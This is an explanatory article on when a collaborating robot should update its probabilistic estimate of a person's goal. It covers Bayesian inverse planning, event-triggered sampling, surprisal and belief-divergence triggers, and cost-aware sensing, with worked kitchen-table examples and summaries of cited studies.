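# When an AI agent should update its estimate of a human's goals

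## What estimating a person's goal involves, and why timing matters

A robot that works with a person has to estimate what the person is trying to do, because people seldom announce it. For example, a person might reach towards a mug and a plate that are side by side on a kitchen table. A robot arm could help by pouring coffee if the person wants the mug, or by passing the cutlery if they want the plate. Until the hand arrives, the robot has to make a best guess from the first part of the movement and any prior information. It also needs a rule for when to revise that guess.

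Engineers usually store the guess as a goal estimate, a probability for each goal the person might have. Many papers call this estimate a belief. Many also write "intent" or "intention" where others write "goal". Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2024) reviewed recent work in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* and warned that these words cover very different things, from the choice of an object to a preference or a whole strategy. Choosing between the mug and the plate is about as simple as a goal can be, because there are only two objects and both are in view.

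### From a movement to a probability

The usual method has roots in psychology. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind or finished an errand, or she may just be taking an erratic route to the same place. They propose that an observer has a rough model of how a sensible person plans, and uses it to work backwards from her movements to the goal that would have made them reasonable.

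Running the model backwards requires a likelihood, the probability that the person would make this movement if they had that goal. People do not move with perfect efficiency, so most systems assume a noisily rational person, also called Boltzmann-rational. Such a person is "exponentially more likely" to choose an action if it has a higher value, as *Multimodal Safe Control for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) puts it. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, write the rule in a form that amounts to this:

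P(action | goal) = exp(β × Q(action, goal)) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all available actions)

Q is the value of the action to someone with that goal. In the running example of a shopper in a grocery store, Q falls with the squared distance to the item and with the effort of moving. The coefficient β sets how strongly Q affects the person's choice. An action with a Q one unit higher than another's is e^β times as likely, or about 1.1 times at β = 0.1 and about 4.5 times at β = 1.5, the lowest and highest settings listed for the shopper. At β = 0, every action is equally likely under every goal, so the robot learns nothing from watching the person.

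*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) calls β "model confidence", meaning how well the robot's model explains the person's motion. This reading is safer than treating β as a measure of how sensible the person is, because someone who reaches past both the mug and the plate may be perfectly rational and want the salt. Lu and colleagues estimate β and the goal together, so a movement that fits none of the listed goals can lower the robot's confidence in its model instead of forcing it to choose between two wrong goals.

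Bayes' rule then makes the new probability of each goal proportional to its old probability times the likelihood of the movement under that goal. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for the plate and 0.5 for the mug. The hand drifts to the plate's side. The model gives that movement a probability of 0.6 if the goal is the plate and 0.3 if it is the mug. The products are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each by their sum, 0.45, gives a new probability of two thirds for the plate and one third for the mug.

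The calculation is easier in odds. The movement is twice as likely under the plate goal as under the other, so it doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. A second movement of the same kind raises them to 4:1, a probability of 0.8 for the plate, and a third to 8:1, or about 0.89. Likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.03 would have moved the estimate just as far, because only their ratio matters. However, a movement that improbable under both goals might be a reason to doubt the list of candidate goals.

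### Four operations that run on different clocks

To help a person, a robot performs four operations, which the literature often conflates. Sensing collects data, such as a camera frame, a joystick reading or the answer to a question. Updating the belief uses those data to produce a new estimate of the person's goal. Re-planning works out a new course of action, and acting carries it out by moving, handing something over or speaking.

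Any of these processes can be periodic, running at fixed intervals, or event-triggered, running only when a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger is often a monitored quantity passing a set value, called the threshold. A robot that updates its goal estimate only on a trigger keeps using its last estimate, called the held estimate, until the next update.

An event that requires the robot to re-plan doesn't always change its estimate of the person's goal, and a change in the estimate doesn't always require a new plan. If a chair slides into the arm's path, the robot has to re-plan, but it has learned nothing about whether the person wants the mug or the plate. If its estimate for the plate rises from 0.60 to 0.65, it may have no reason to change its plan. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) treats re-planning as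 a separate operation with its own triggers, and reports nine re-planning events in one representative run with a joystick user.

The split between updating a goal estimate and acting on it is clearest in *Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a search-and-rescue drone that shares a set of tasks with a person. The drone revises its estimate at every time step, using the person's distance and heading relative to each task. It changes its own target only if the leading goal has a probability of at least 0.5 and the drone is not already close to the unfinished task it was heading for. Both conditions are meant to stop it from swinging between targets while the estimate is ambiguous. On real hardware, the person and drone finished in 20.6 seconds on average, compared with 27.6 seconds when the drone flew to the nearest unfinished task. That baseline had no goal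 estimate, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the threshold.

The simulated layouts had three tasks. Once one is complete, two remain, and the likelier of the two goals always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the threshold no longer has any effect. At the kitchen table, it would have no effect from the start.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the timing of three steps in a robot arm that a person steers by joystick. The probabilities of the candidate goals change at every time step, and a language model renews the list of candidates less often. The arm adds its own motion to the person's only while one goal's probability is above 0.8, and even then it contributes a tenth of the combined command. With the numbers from the kitchen table example, two movements towards the plate would bring the estimate to exactly 0.8, so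 the arm would still add nothing. It would begin to assist after the third movement, when the estimate had been updated three times.

### Why an extra update should not hurt

There is a respectable argument that a robot should never put off updating its estimate of a person's goal. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who can make a free observation before choosing should expect to do at least as well by observing first as by choosing straight away. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through the proof and traces its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

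Without the observation, the agent must choose one act for every case. Observing first lets it choose the best act for each possible result, and it can still choose the same act every time, so the observation cannot lower its average payoff. Mathematically, a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, where the sums run over the possible results and the maxima over the available acts.

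If the right help is worth 1 and the wrong help 0, a robot that acts at once on even odds can expect 0.5. If it watches one movement first, it can expect 0.65. With probability 0.45 it sees the drift towards the plate, chooses the plate, and is right two times in three, which contributes 0.30. With probability 0.55 it sees some other movement, chooses the mug, and is right about 64% of the time, which contributes 0.35. If the robot had started at 0.9 for the plate, even a contrary movement would have left the plate ahead. It would have made the same choice either way, so watching would not have changed its expected value.

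Good's result also covers data that the agent already has. Torsell recounts that Good treated consulting one's own records as another observation, worth making "provided that the cost is negligible". The argument therefore applies to a robot's updating as well as its sensing. Unprocessed frames in its memory are also worth using if processing them takes negligible resources.

The theorem concerns the expected result, so a single update can still mislead. A person who wants the mug will still make the plate-side movement three times in ten, and the robot will then become more confident of the wrong goal. The proof also depends on certain conditions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists act-state independence, dynamic consistency and well-behaved prior probabilities, and the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion false. Act-state independence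 matters most around people. It requires that the agent's choice not affect the facts it is uncertain about, but a person who sees the arm swing towards the cutlery may decide to take the plate after all.

A robot has a good reason to delay or skip an update only if its model has errors, or if observing or updating takes time or other resources.

### What frequent updating costs

The most familiar reason to delay updating an estimate is the computation it takes. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) shows in general terms that when each piece of evidence takes effort to process, an agent stops once it has enough. In robotics, the amount of computation depends on the operation. Fang and colleagues' update takes a handful of arithmetic steps per task and runs as fast as the controller. Forecasting where a person will walk takes much more computation. Lu and colleagues report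 that earlier robots that made such forecasts had to move slowly because their predictions were slow, and could handle two people at most. Their own version, which runs on a graphics processor, makes 125 predictions a second, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. Faster hardware can therefore remove a computational reason for waiting.

Sensing uses bandwidth if the camera and the computer are in different places, because every frame has to be sent between them. It also reduces privacy, since a robot that tracks a person's hands and gaze all day collects far more information about a household than one that looks only when it has a reason to. Updating the estimate of the person's goal less often doesn't protect privacy if the camera keeps recording.

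Estimating a goal can also take up the person's attention. A question can settle the goal at once, but it interrupts them. In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues gave a drone ambiguous spoken commands. A version that asked about every uncertainty averaged 2.7 questions per command, while a version that asked only when the answer could change the plan averaged 1.3. Both succeeded every time, and a version that never asked succeeded in a third of cases. A robot can also interrupt by acting too soon. Fu and colleagues compared their robot arm with CASPER, a system that takes over a whole skill once it has confirmed a goal. Some of their 12 participants complained that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". They objected to the robot's actions, and a robot could have revised its estimate just as often without disturbing them.

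Model error is the more serious objection, because it can make the estimate worse as evidence accumulates. Suppose the camera catches one drift of the hand in ten successive frames, and the model counts each frame as independent evidence at 2:1. The odds go from 1:1 to 1,024:1 because of a single movement. The calculation applies Bayes' rule correctly but wrongly assumes that the frames are independent. Fu and colleagues average the joystick input over one second before they use it, which smooths out jitter, but overlapping averages are not independent evidence either.

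According to *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), the noisily rational model allows for slips in single actions but not for mistaken plans or goals. If a person goes to the wrong cupboard for a mug, they move efficiently towards the wrong place, and an agent using this model treats each movement as evidence that they want whatever is kept there.

A robot that acts on every fluctuation in its estimate of a person's goal keeps switching plans. *Proactive Robot Control for Collaborative Manipulation Using Human Intent* (2023) calls fast switching after misclassified intent a valid concern and measures how often its controllers switch. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a study of shared control in navigation, shows how this looks to the user. Participants steered a simulated robot through a false goal to reach the true one behind it. One of the comparison methods mistook the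 false goal for the real one and kept the robot from leaving, so it oscillated on the spot.

### What waiting costs

The opposite risk is acting on an outdated estimate. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured its effect in an online game in which 196 people shared tasks with simulated robots. One robot kept to its first plan unless the plan broke down. Another re-planned each time the person reached a goal, and a predictive robot re-planned while the person was still on the way. For half of the participants, the predictive robot had to infer the goal from the person's motion. It had the wrong goal in about 27% of time steps, but it still finished 0.47 seconds sooner per trial than the robot that re-planned when the person reached a goal, and participants rated it 0.91 points higher on a seven-point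 scale. When the predictive robot had perfect knowledge of the goal, its lead was 0.69 seconds. Acting early on an imperfect estimate therefore worked better than waiting for a correct one, at least in a game where mistakes had minor consequences. The robots differed both in when they received information about the goal and in when they re-planned, so the result reflects the combined effect of the two.

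*Robot Trajectron V2* describes experiments in which monkeys with brain implants steered a virtual robot towards a target, with or without help from a controller that predicted where they were going. With a fixed obstacle in the way, help raised the success rate from 42.0% to 71.5%. In another test, with one monkey, the target jumped to a new place when the robot was roughly halfway there, and help lowered the monkey's success rate from 79.7% to 67.4%. According to the study, the controller had often already assigned high confidence to the old target and overrode the late change of course.

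That controller ran 20 times a second, so it had plenty of opportunities to update, but an estimate can still be out of date if each update moves it too little. If the plate has a probability of 0.95, the odds are 19:1 in its favour, and five movements that each favour the mug by 2:1 would reverse them. At 0.999, it would take ten. Fu and colleagues cap every goal's probability at 0.95 to prevent this overconfidence. Hoffman and colleagues argue more generally that any inference about people will "expire quickly" because people adapt to whatever the robot does.

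Frequent updates at regular intervals are often good enough when sensing takes few resources and the model is decent. The alternatives tie the update to an event. A robot can revise its estimate when the person does something its current estimate made improbable, when another observation would add enough information to justify the resources it takes, when there is evidence that the person has switched goals, or when the person pushes it, pulls it or takes control.

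## Updating when the person does something unexpected

Event-triggered updating comes from control engineering, where a sensor and a controller often share a limited network. Under the simplest rule, called send-on-delta, the sensor reports a value only when it differs from the last reported value by more than a set amount. With a threshold of 5 cm, a sensor tracking a person's hand would send about six reports while the hand moved 30 cm to a plate, and none while the hand rested on the table.

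Practical designs usually add a minimum interval between reports. Without one, a noisy reading could set off a burst of reports, and in some mathematical models, infinitely many in a finite time. But if a sudden change occurs just after a report, it can't be reported until the interval ends.

### Events against a clock

*Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares such a rule with sampling at fixed intervals, keeping the average number of samples the same. In the simplest case, a value wanders at random until the controller samples it and pushes it back to zero. Event-based sampling cut the variance, the average squared distance from zero, by two-thirds.

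A short calculation gives the same figure. Suppose the variance grows by 1 unit per second. If the controller resets the value every h seconds, the variance climbs from 0 to h and averages h/2. If it instead resets the value whenever it reaches +d or −d, the average time between resets is d² seconds and the average squared distance is d²/6. Setting d² equal to h gives both schemes the same average reset rate, with average variances of h/2 and h/6, a factor of three apart. Periodic resetting does worse because some resets come when the value has barely moved and others come long after it has moved too far.

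*On minimum-variance event-triggered control* proves that no other event-triggered controller with the same average sampling rate does better in this one-dimensional case. The advantage shrinks with more dimensions. For a point that wanders equally in n independent directions, the ratio of the two variances is 1 + 2/n, which is 3 in one dimension and about 1.7 in three.

In a later paper, *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (2002), Åström and Bernhardsson claim better performance only "for some simple systems". A reaching hand is not one of them, because it doesn't wander at random. If it moves at a steady speed, it crosses the 5 cm threshold at regular intervals, so send-on-delta becomes periodic sampling and loses its advantage.

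*Event-based State Estimation* (2017) contrasts send-on-delta with innovation-based triggering, which handles steady movement better. In innovation-based triggering, the sensor compares each reading with a model's prediction and reports only when the difference passes a threshold. If the model predicts the reach to the plate correctly, the sensor sends nothing during the 30 cm movement. It reports when the hand stops, swerves or speeds up. This rule is closer to what a robot needs, since an expected movement gives it little reason to reconsider the person's goal.

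With either trigger, the sensor has to keep watching. The savings are in messages and in whatever the receiver does with them.

### Why silence is evidence

When a sensor and an estimator are separate, the absence of a report carries information, provided that the estimator has the trigger rule. The sensor took a reading and the reading fell within the range that needs no report. *Improved event-based particle filtering in resource-constrained remote state estimation* (2022) builds this into Bayes' rule by treating the whole range as the observation. For a person's goal, the likelihood of silence is:

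P(no report | goal) = the sum of P(reading | goal) over all readings that would not set off a report

Suppose the robot at the kitchen table starts with even odds that the person wants the plate or the mug. A send-on-delta sensor on the person's wrist reports only when the hand has moved more than 5 cm. The probability of a report in the next half-second is 0.8 if the person wants the plate and 0.4 if they want the mug, which is nearer. Half a second passes without a report. The probability of this was 0.2 if they want the plate and 0.6 if they want the mug, so the odds become 3:1 in favour of the mug. A robot that didn't update without a report would still have the odds at 1:1.

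Freezing the estimate causes larger errors when a prediction error triggers each message. Silence then means the hand is moving as predicted, possibly fast. An estimator that holds the last reported position will still place the hand at the edge of the table after it has reached the plate. *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (2016) avoids this by running the model forward whenever no message arrives. To keep the estimator simple, it ignores the extra evidence in the silence itself, which it calls negative information. According to *Event-based State Estimation*, engineers can then use a standard Kalman filter, a common method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy readings.

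Treating the absence of a measurement as information can keep an estimate accurate through long gaps. *Event-triggered Observability* (2022) simulates an estimator that receives a measurement in about 45% of time steps. When no measurement arrives, the estimator uses that fact to narrow the range of possible states, and its error stays small.

Inference from silence fails if messages get lost, because the receiver can't tell a lost report from a reading that didn't need one. Some designs therefore force a report if none has been sent within a maximum interval. The inference also fails if nothing was observing the person, since a camera that is switched off gives no evidence about their goal, however long the silence lasts.

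### Sharing an estimate of a person's push

In *Event-Triggered Distributed Variable Admittance Control for Human–Multi-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Jahani Moghaddam and Arrichiello (2026) applied these rules to people and robots carrying an object together. They simulated four robot arms holding a 2 kg object while a simulated person pushed it towards a target. The arms had no force sensors, so each one inferred the push from the difference between expected and measured motion, then shared its estimate with its neighbours.

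An arm sent a message when its estimate had changed by more than 0.02 since the last message and at least 0.08 seconds had passed. It also sent one whenever 0.25 seconds passed without a message. The receiving arm gave each message less weight as it aged.

Jahani Moghaddam and Arrichiello report that event-triggered sharing used about 70% fewer messages than having the arms share their estimates at every step. Their other figures imply a larger cut, with 50 to 100 messages per robot instead of 500, and 312 instead of about 2,000 in a comparison with an earlier method. The typical error in the estimated force was 0.08 newtons, and it rose to between 0.092 and 0.11 newtons when they added 10% errors to the robots' models. Event-triggered sharing increased the force error by about 5% to 8%. The typical error in the object's position was about 0.10 mm, compared with 0.07 mm under constant sharing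 and 0.20 mm under periodic sharing.

The force error of 0.08 is less impressive than it sounds. The text describes pushes of 5 to 20 newtons, but the plotted force stays below 1.8 newtons, so the error is more than 4% of the push. The simulated person also pushed in proportion to the distance from the target, which is much more regular than how a real person pushes.

Each arm revised its own estimate at every time step, and the trigger controlled only when the arm shared it. The estimated quantity was a force, which is evidence about where the person wants the object to go but is not a probability for each goal.

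### Surprisal as a trigger for beliefs

For a goal estimate, the size of a movement is a poor trigger, because a large movement may be exactly what the robot expected. A better candidate is surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the robot had given to what then happened:

surprisal = −ln P(movement)

P(movement) = the sum over all goals of P(movement | goal) × P(goal)

Surprisal calculated with natural logarithms is in nats. With a threshold of 2 nats, the trigger fires for any movement with a probability below e⁻², or about 0.135. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.95 to the plate being the goal and 0.05 to the mug. The hand then makes a movement that has a probability of 0.05 if the goal is the plate and 0.6 if it is the mug. The movement's overall probability is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0775, so its surprisal is about 2.56 nats and the trigger fires.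 Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of the plate from 0.95 to about 0.61.

A surprising movement isn't necessarily informative about the goal. If a movement has a probability of 0.05 whether the person wants the mug or the plate, its surprisal is about 3 nats, but the odds between the two goals don't change. As with the reach for the salt, the list of goals or the model of the person may be wrong, and applying Bayes' rule again to the same list won't help.

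Surprisal also depends on how many reasonable options the person has. If ten routes to the plate are equally good, each has a probability of 0.1 and a surprisal of 2.3 nats, so a threshold of 2 nats would flag any of them as unexpected. For continuous measurements, the model gives a probability density, whose logarithm changes with the units, so a threshold that works in centimetres has to be reset for metres.

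Using surprisal to decide when to make an ordinary update has a more basic problem. To calculate surprisal, the robot needs P(movement), which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. It finds this by multiplying the movement's likelihood under each goal by that goal's current probability, then adding the results. After that, only the division remains, so the trigger saves almost no computation, and it can discard useful evidence.

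For example, suppose ten movements each have a probability of 0.6 under the plate goal and 0.5 under the mug goal. None has a surprisal much above 0.6 nats, so none triggers an update. But if the movements are independent, together they shift the odds from 1:1 to about 6:1 in favor of the plate goal. A robot that skipped them would still be at even odds, unless it stored the movements and processed them all at the next trigger.

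Surprisal is therefore more useful for starting something expensive, such as a search for a better model of the person.

### Switching to another model of the person

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others want and believe. A full Bayesian version considers every combination of goal and belief, which takes a lot of computation. In *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind for Explaining Behavior*, Pöppel and Kopp (2018) instead start with a simple model of the person and replace it only when the person's behaviour becomes too surprising.

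In one experiment, 122 people recruited online steered a figure through six mazes, each 20 blocks by 13, and produced 687 completed paths. In one condition, participants could see the whole maze and the single exit they had to reach. In another, they could see where four exits were but had to get within sight of each one to learn its colour, and only one colour was right. In the third, they could see the exit but only the three blocks of maze around them. An observer who ignored what the participants could see would misread many of their detours.

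The simplest model assumes that the person knows the maze and where the right exit is, so the only unknown is which of four exits they want. A second model also includes the 24 possible arrangements of the colours. A third assumes that the person knows where the exit is but treats any unseen part of the maze as open. The full model allows for all of these possibilities at once.

The switching model starts with the simplest model and adds up the surprisal of each action. When the total passes 20, it tests all three simple models on the whole path so far and adopts the one with the lowest total surprisal. It then raises the threshold by 50%, to 30, then 45 and so on, to avoid repeatedly switching back and forth. The active model updates the goal probabilities after every action, while the threshold determines when to reconsider the assumptions about what the person knows.

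The table gives the average total surprisal per path, where lower means that the model predicted the person's actions better.

| What participants could see | Full model | Simplest model | Switching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole maze and the right exit | 29.1 | 13.8 | 13.1 |
| Whole maze and four unidentified exits | 48.9 | 75.4 | 48.8 |
| The right exit and nearby blocks only | 53.1 | 54.6 | 40.9 |
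| All conditions | 43.7 | 47.8 | 34.2 |

The full model did badly when participants knew everything because it spread its probability over many beliefs they did not have. With four unidentified exits, it did as well as the switching model. The switching model tested its alternatives only 1.4 times per path on average.

Pöppel and Kopp (2019) measured the computing times again in an extended version, *Satisficing Mentalizing*. The full model took 33.2 milliseconds per action and the switching model took 2.6. Participants took about 590 milliseconds per action, so even the full model could have kept up in these mazes. The switching model's speed would matter in a larger problem, where the number of combinations grows quickly.

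The accuracy result needs more caution because the switching model's score leaves out the bad predictions it made before it switched. When it ends on a particular simple model, it receives that model's score for the whole path. The full model's score includes every prediction it made along the way, so some of the gap between 34.2 and 43.7 comes from hindsight. The comparison also measures how well each model predicted the next action. Pöppel and Kopp argue that this is a good guide to whether the model had understood the person, but they did not report how often each model identified the right exit.

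On a long enough path, the trigger will fire even if the person behaves exactly as expected, because the running total of surprisal never goes down and even likely actions add a little to it. At an average of 0.4 per action, the total would pass the threshold of 20 after just over 50 actions, and the shortest routes in the mazes ranged from 21 to 65 steps. An average over recent actions would avoid this, although it would need its own threshold.

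Pöppel and Kopp also tested a measure that reduces the problem of equally good options. It takes the logarithm of 1 plus the difference between the probability of the most likely action and the probability of the action the person chose. The result is zero if the person picks any of the actions tied for most likely. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but the measure took longer to compute because it requires the probability of every available action.

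The switching model can also be slow to switch. In one example, a participant looked at an exit and turned away on the 34th action, which makes little sense for somebody who already knows where the right exit is. The switching model did not adopt the model that allowed for uncertainty about the exits until the 64th action, because until then that model scored worse over the whole path. Judging each model on the entire past protects against overreacting to one odd action, but old evidence can then outweigh a clear recent signal.

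### Re-planning when a prediction fails

Some event triggers determine when an agent acts without changing its beliefs about what the person wants. *Dual-Agent Multiple-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a rehabilitation robot that begins its next step only when its arm is close enough to the current waypoint and is settling.

In *Intermittent Active Inference*, Klar, Stein and colleagues (2026) test triggers that come between belief and action. In active inference, an agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. This quantity is lower for plans that should lead to observations the agent prefers or reduce its uncertainty. In their experiments, the researchers dropped the uncertainty term because it took a lot of computation and had no visible effect in early tests.

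An ordinary active inference agent senses, updates its belief, plans and acts at every time step. The tested agents did the same, except that they made a new plan only when a trigger fired or the current plan ran out. The experiment therefore shows the effect of re-planning less often, but gives no evidence about updating beliefs less often.

When an agent chooses a plan, it predicts what it will believe at each later step. The belief-divergence trigger compares that prediction with the agent's actual belief after each new observation. If the difference passes a threshold, the agent makes a new plan. This trigger is the probabilistic counterpart of the prediction-error trigger in intermittent control, a theory of human movement in which people use feedback only at separate moments.

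The expected-free-energy trigger checks whether the plan still looks as good as it did. After each observation, the agent simulates the rest of its plan from its new belief and recalculates the expected free energy. If the result is higher (worse) than the original forecast for the same steps, the agent re-plans. This requires no threshold, but it adds a simulation at every step.

The task was a one-dimensional version of pointing with a mouse. The agent stood in for the computer user, so its belief was about the cursor and the target instead of another person's goal. It had to move a cursor into a target and keep it there for the rest of a two-second trial. Klar and colleagues ran 120 trials for each type of agent, ten for each combination of six target positions and two target widths. Observations were noisy and arrived 100 milliseconds late. At each planning phase, the agent sampled 1,000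 plans, each with 12 steps of 0.02 seconds, and picked the best.

The ordinary agent planned at all 100 steps. It took 49.8 seconds to compute a trial on average and kept the cursor on the target 76.4% of the time. With the expected-free-energy trigger, the agent planned 64.1 times, took 42.6 seconds and stayed on target 75.4% of the time. Planning 36% less often saved only about 14% of the computing time because of the extra simulation.

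As the threshold for the belief-divergence trigger rose, the number of planning phases fell from 64.5 to 28.4 and computing time fell from 38.0 seconds to 26.1. Mean time on target fell to 74.7% at a threshold of 50, 74.2% at 60 and 74.3% at 70, about two points below the ordinary agent, but no threshold produced a statistically significant difference. Since a plan lasts 12 steps, any agent had to plan at least nine times per trial, so even at the highest threshold the agent planned about three times as often as it had to.

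Klar and colleagues also tested agents that combined the two triggers. These agents stayed on target between 76.3% and 76.9% of the time, but they re-planned more often, and some took longer than the ordinary agent. Klar and colleagues recommend using only one of the triggers.

The savings depended on how much work each planning phase involved. When the agents sampled 5,000 plans at a time, the ordinary agent took 185.9 seconds per trial, compared with 137.6 for the expected-free-energy trigger and 83.6 for belief divergence with a threshold of 30. With 100 plans or fewer, the expected-free-energy trigger made the agent slower than if it had planned at every step. The agents with triggers also performed worse than the ordinary one when they sampled 500 plans or fewer. With fewer samples, an agent is more likely to choose a poor plan, and an agent that plans less often follows that plan for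 longer.

### A mislabelled divergence

Klar and colleagues call their measure of belief divergence the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the formula they print is a different one. It is built from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and gives a different answer depending on which comes first. If P is the predicted belief and Q the actual one, the printed formula is:

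½ × [KL(P, Q) + KL(Q, P)]

This is a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

½ × [KL(P, M) + KL(Q, M)]

The Jensen-Shannon divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so thresholds of 30 to 70 would never have triggered re-planning. The symmetrised version in the printed formula has no upper limit. Changing the threshold did change how often the agents re-planned, which is consistent with the printed formula but not with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Anyone who replaced the printed formula with a standard Jensen-Shannon function and kept the published thresholds would have an agent that re-planned only when its plan ran out.

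The formula also shows how large these thresholds are. If both beliefs are one-dimensional bell curves of the same width, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. A threshold of 30 then requires the actual belief to be almost eight standard deviations from the prediction, and a threshold of 70 almost twelve. The divergence also rises if the agent becomes much more certain than it had predicted, even if the centres are the same. In that case it passes 30 when one curve is about eleven times as wide as the other. An agent can therefore re-plan because it has become more certain where something is, even if the thing is exactly where the agent thought.

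### How each trigger fails

The expected-free-energy trigger fires only when the current plan looks worse than it did before. Klar and colleagues describe an agent that has not yet seen the target and picks a plan that moves in roughly the right direction. When the agent sees the target, its uncertainty falls and the plan looks better than before, so the trigger doesn't fire. The agent therefore doesn't look for a new plan, even though a much better one may now be available.

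The same thing could happen at the kitchen table. A robot that thinks the person is equally likely to want the mug or the plate might move its arm to a point halfway between the coffee and the cutlery. If the person then clearly reaches for the plate, the halfway plan is no worse than the robot had forecast, and may be better because the arm is already closer to the cutlery, so the robot could carry on to the halfway point when it should go straight for the cutlery. A belief-divergence trigger would catch this because the probability of the plate has risen sharply.

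The agent can also start a new planning phase when the person has done nothing unexpected. It estimates expected free energy from random samples, and the tested trigger fires on any increase in that estimate, however small, so noise alone can set it off. Klar and colleagues consider this minor in practice and suggest requiring the increase to exceed a margin if it becomes a problem, but that would bring back the threshold the trigger was meant to avoid.

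A belief-divergence trigger fails to stop a bad plan when its threshold is too high. In some trials, the cursor was already inside the target, but the agent kept following a plan that moved it out again. The agent had sampled its plans poorly, and its belief stayed too close to the prediction to set off the trigger. A lower threshold helps only if something unexpected happens, because the trigger measures prediction error rather than the quality of the plan. If the agent correctly predicts that a bad plan will move the cursor off the target, the error is zero at every step and the trigger doesn't fire.

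Klar and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold where mistakes are dangerous, or learning it from repeated trials. They also suggest that the agent wait between plans for at least as long as the delay in perception, so that it can observe the effect of one plan before making another.

The paper describes, but does not test, an agent that skips the belief update when it expects to learn little from the next observation. The agent would need to estimate the observation's value in advance. It couldn't use prediction error to decide whether to update, because it would have to process the observation to find out whether it was surprising.

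## Updating when a new observation is worth its cost

A robot can avoid unnecessary observations by first estimating how much it is likely to learn from each one about the person's goal. It then observes only if the expected benefit justifies taking and processing a camera image, or interrupting the person.

### How much a look should reveal

Entropy is the usual measure of uncertainty. For a goal estimate b, the formula is:

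H(b) = −(the sum over all goals of b(goal) × ln b(goal))

Entropy is zero when one goal has all the probability, and highest when every goal is equally likely. For two goals, it is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, at even odds and 0.325 nats when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

The information gain from an observation is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. The robot doesn't yet know what it will see, so it averages over the possible results:

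expected information gain = H(b) − (the sum over all results of P(result) × H(b after that result))

In the kitchen example, the drift towards the plate's side had a probability of 0.6 under the plate goal and 0.3 under the mug goal, or 0.45 overall at even odds. Seeing it would leave an entropy of 0.637 nats, and seeing some other movement would leave 0.655. The average is 0.647, so the expected information gain is 0.046 nats.

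To weigh nats against a sensing cost, the designer has to put both on one scale. Tian, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-Effective Sensing for Goal Inference*, minimise this sum:

w_h × H(b) + w_a × u

Here u is 1 if the robot takes a measurement and 0 if it doesn't, w_a is the cost of a measurement, and w_h sets how much the designer cares about uncertainty. Skipping the measurement leaves w_h × (the current entropy). Taking it leaves w_h × (the expected entropy afterwards) + w_a. Measuring is at least as good when:

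w_h × (expected information gain) ≥ w_a

With w_h = 1 and w_a = 0.03, the robot looks when the odds are even, because the expected gain of 0.046 nats is more than 0.03. If the plate has a probability of 0.9, the expected gain is only 0.017 nats, so the robot doesn't look. A single result can still make the robot less certain. Starting from 0.9, a movement that favours the mug would raise the entropy from 0.325 to 0.444 nats, although the average gain over all results is never negative.

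The gain also depends on when the agent looks. At the start of a reach, the hand may move the same way for either object, in which case looking then gives no information. Suppose that later, where the two paths diverge, the hand turns towards the plate with probability 0.9 under one goal and 0.1 under the other. Starting from even odds, a look at that point has an expected gain of 0.368 nats, eight times the gain from looking at the drift.

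### Planning a series of measurements

The one-step rule counts only the uncertainty at the next moment, but what the robot learns now will still be useful later. If the penalty for a look is 0.1, a gain of 0.046 nats is too small to justify one. Over five time steps without another look, however, the same gain lowers the total entropy by 0.23, which is more than the penalty. The robot might do even better by waiting until the paths diverge, so Tian and colleagues plan several steps ahead.

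Their robot has a list of goals and a typical path to each one. It runs one Kalman filter per goal, which predicts where the person's movement should have reached if they have that goal. When the robot takes a measurement, it compares it with each filter's prediction. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the goals whose filters predicted well and lower the others.

When the robot takes no measurement, the filters keep predicting and their margins of error grow, but the goal estimate does not change. This is correct because no sensor was in use, so the lack of data is not evidence about the human's goal.

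At each time step, the robot considers every possible sequence of measuring and not measuring over the next few steps. Five steps give 32 sequences. For each goal, it simulates random futures with varying movement and sensor noise, and works out how its estimate would change under each sequence. It weights the futures by the current goal probabilities and picks the sequence with the lowest total of expected entropy and sensing cost. It carries out only the first decision, then repeats the calculation at the next step. Engineers call this model predictive control.

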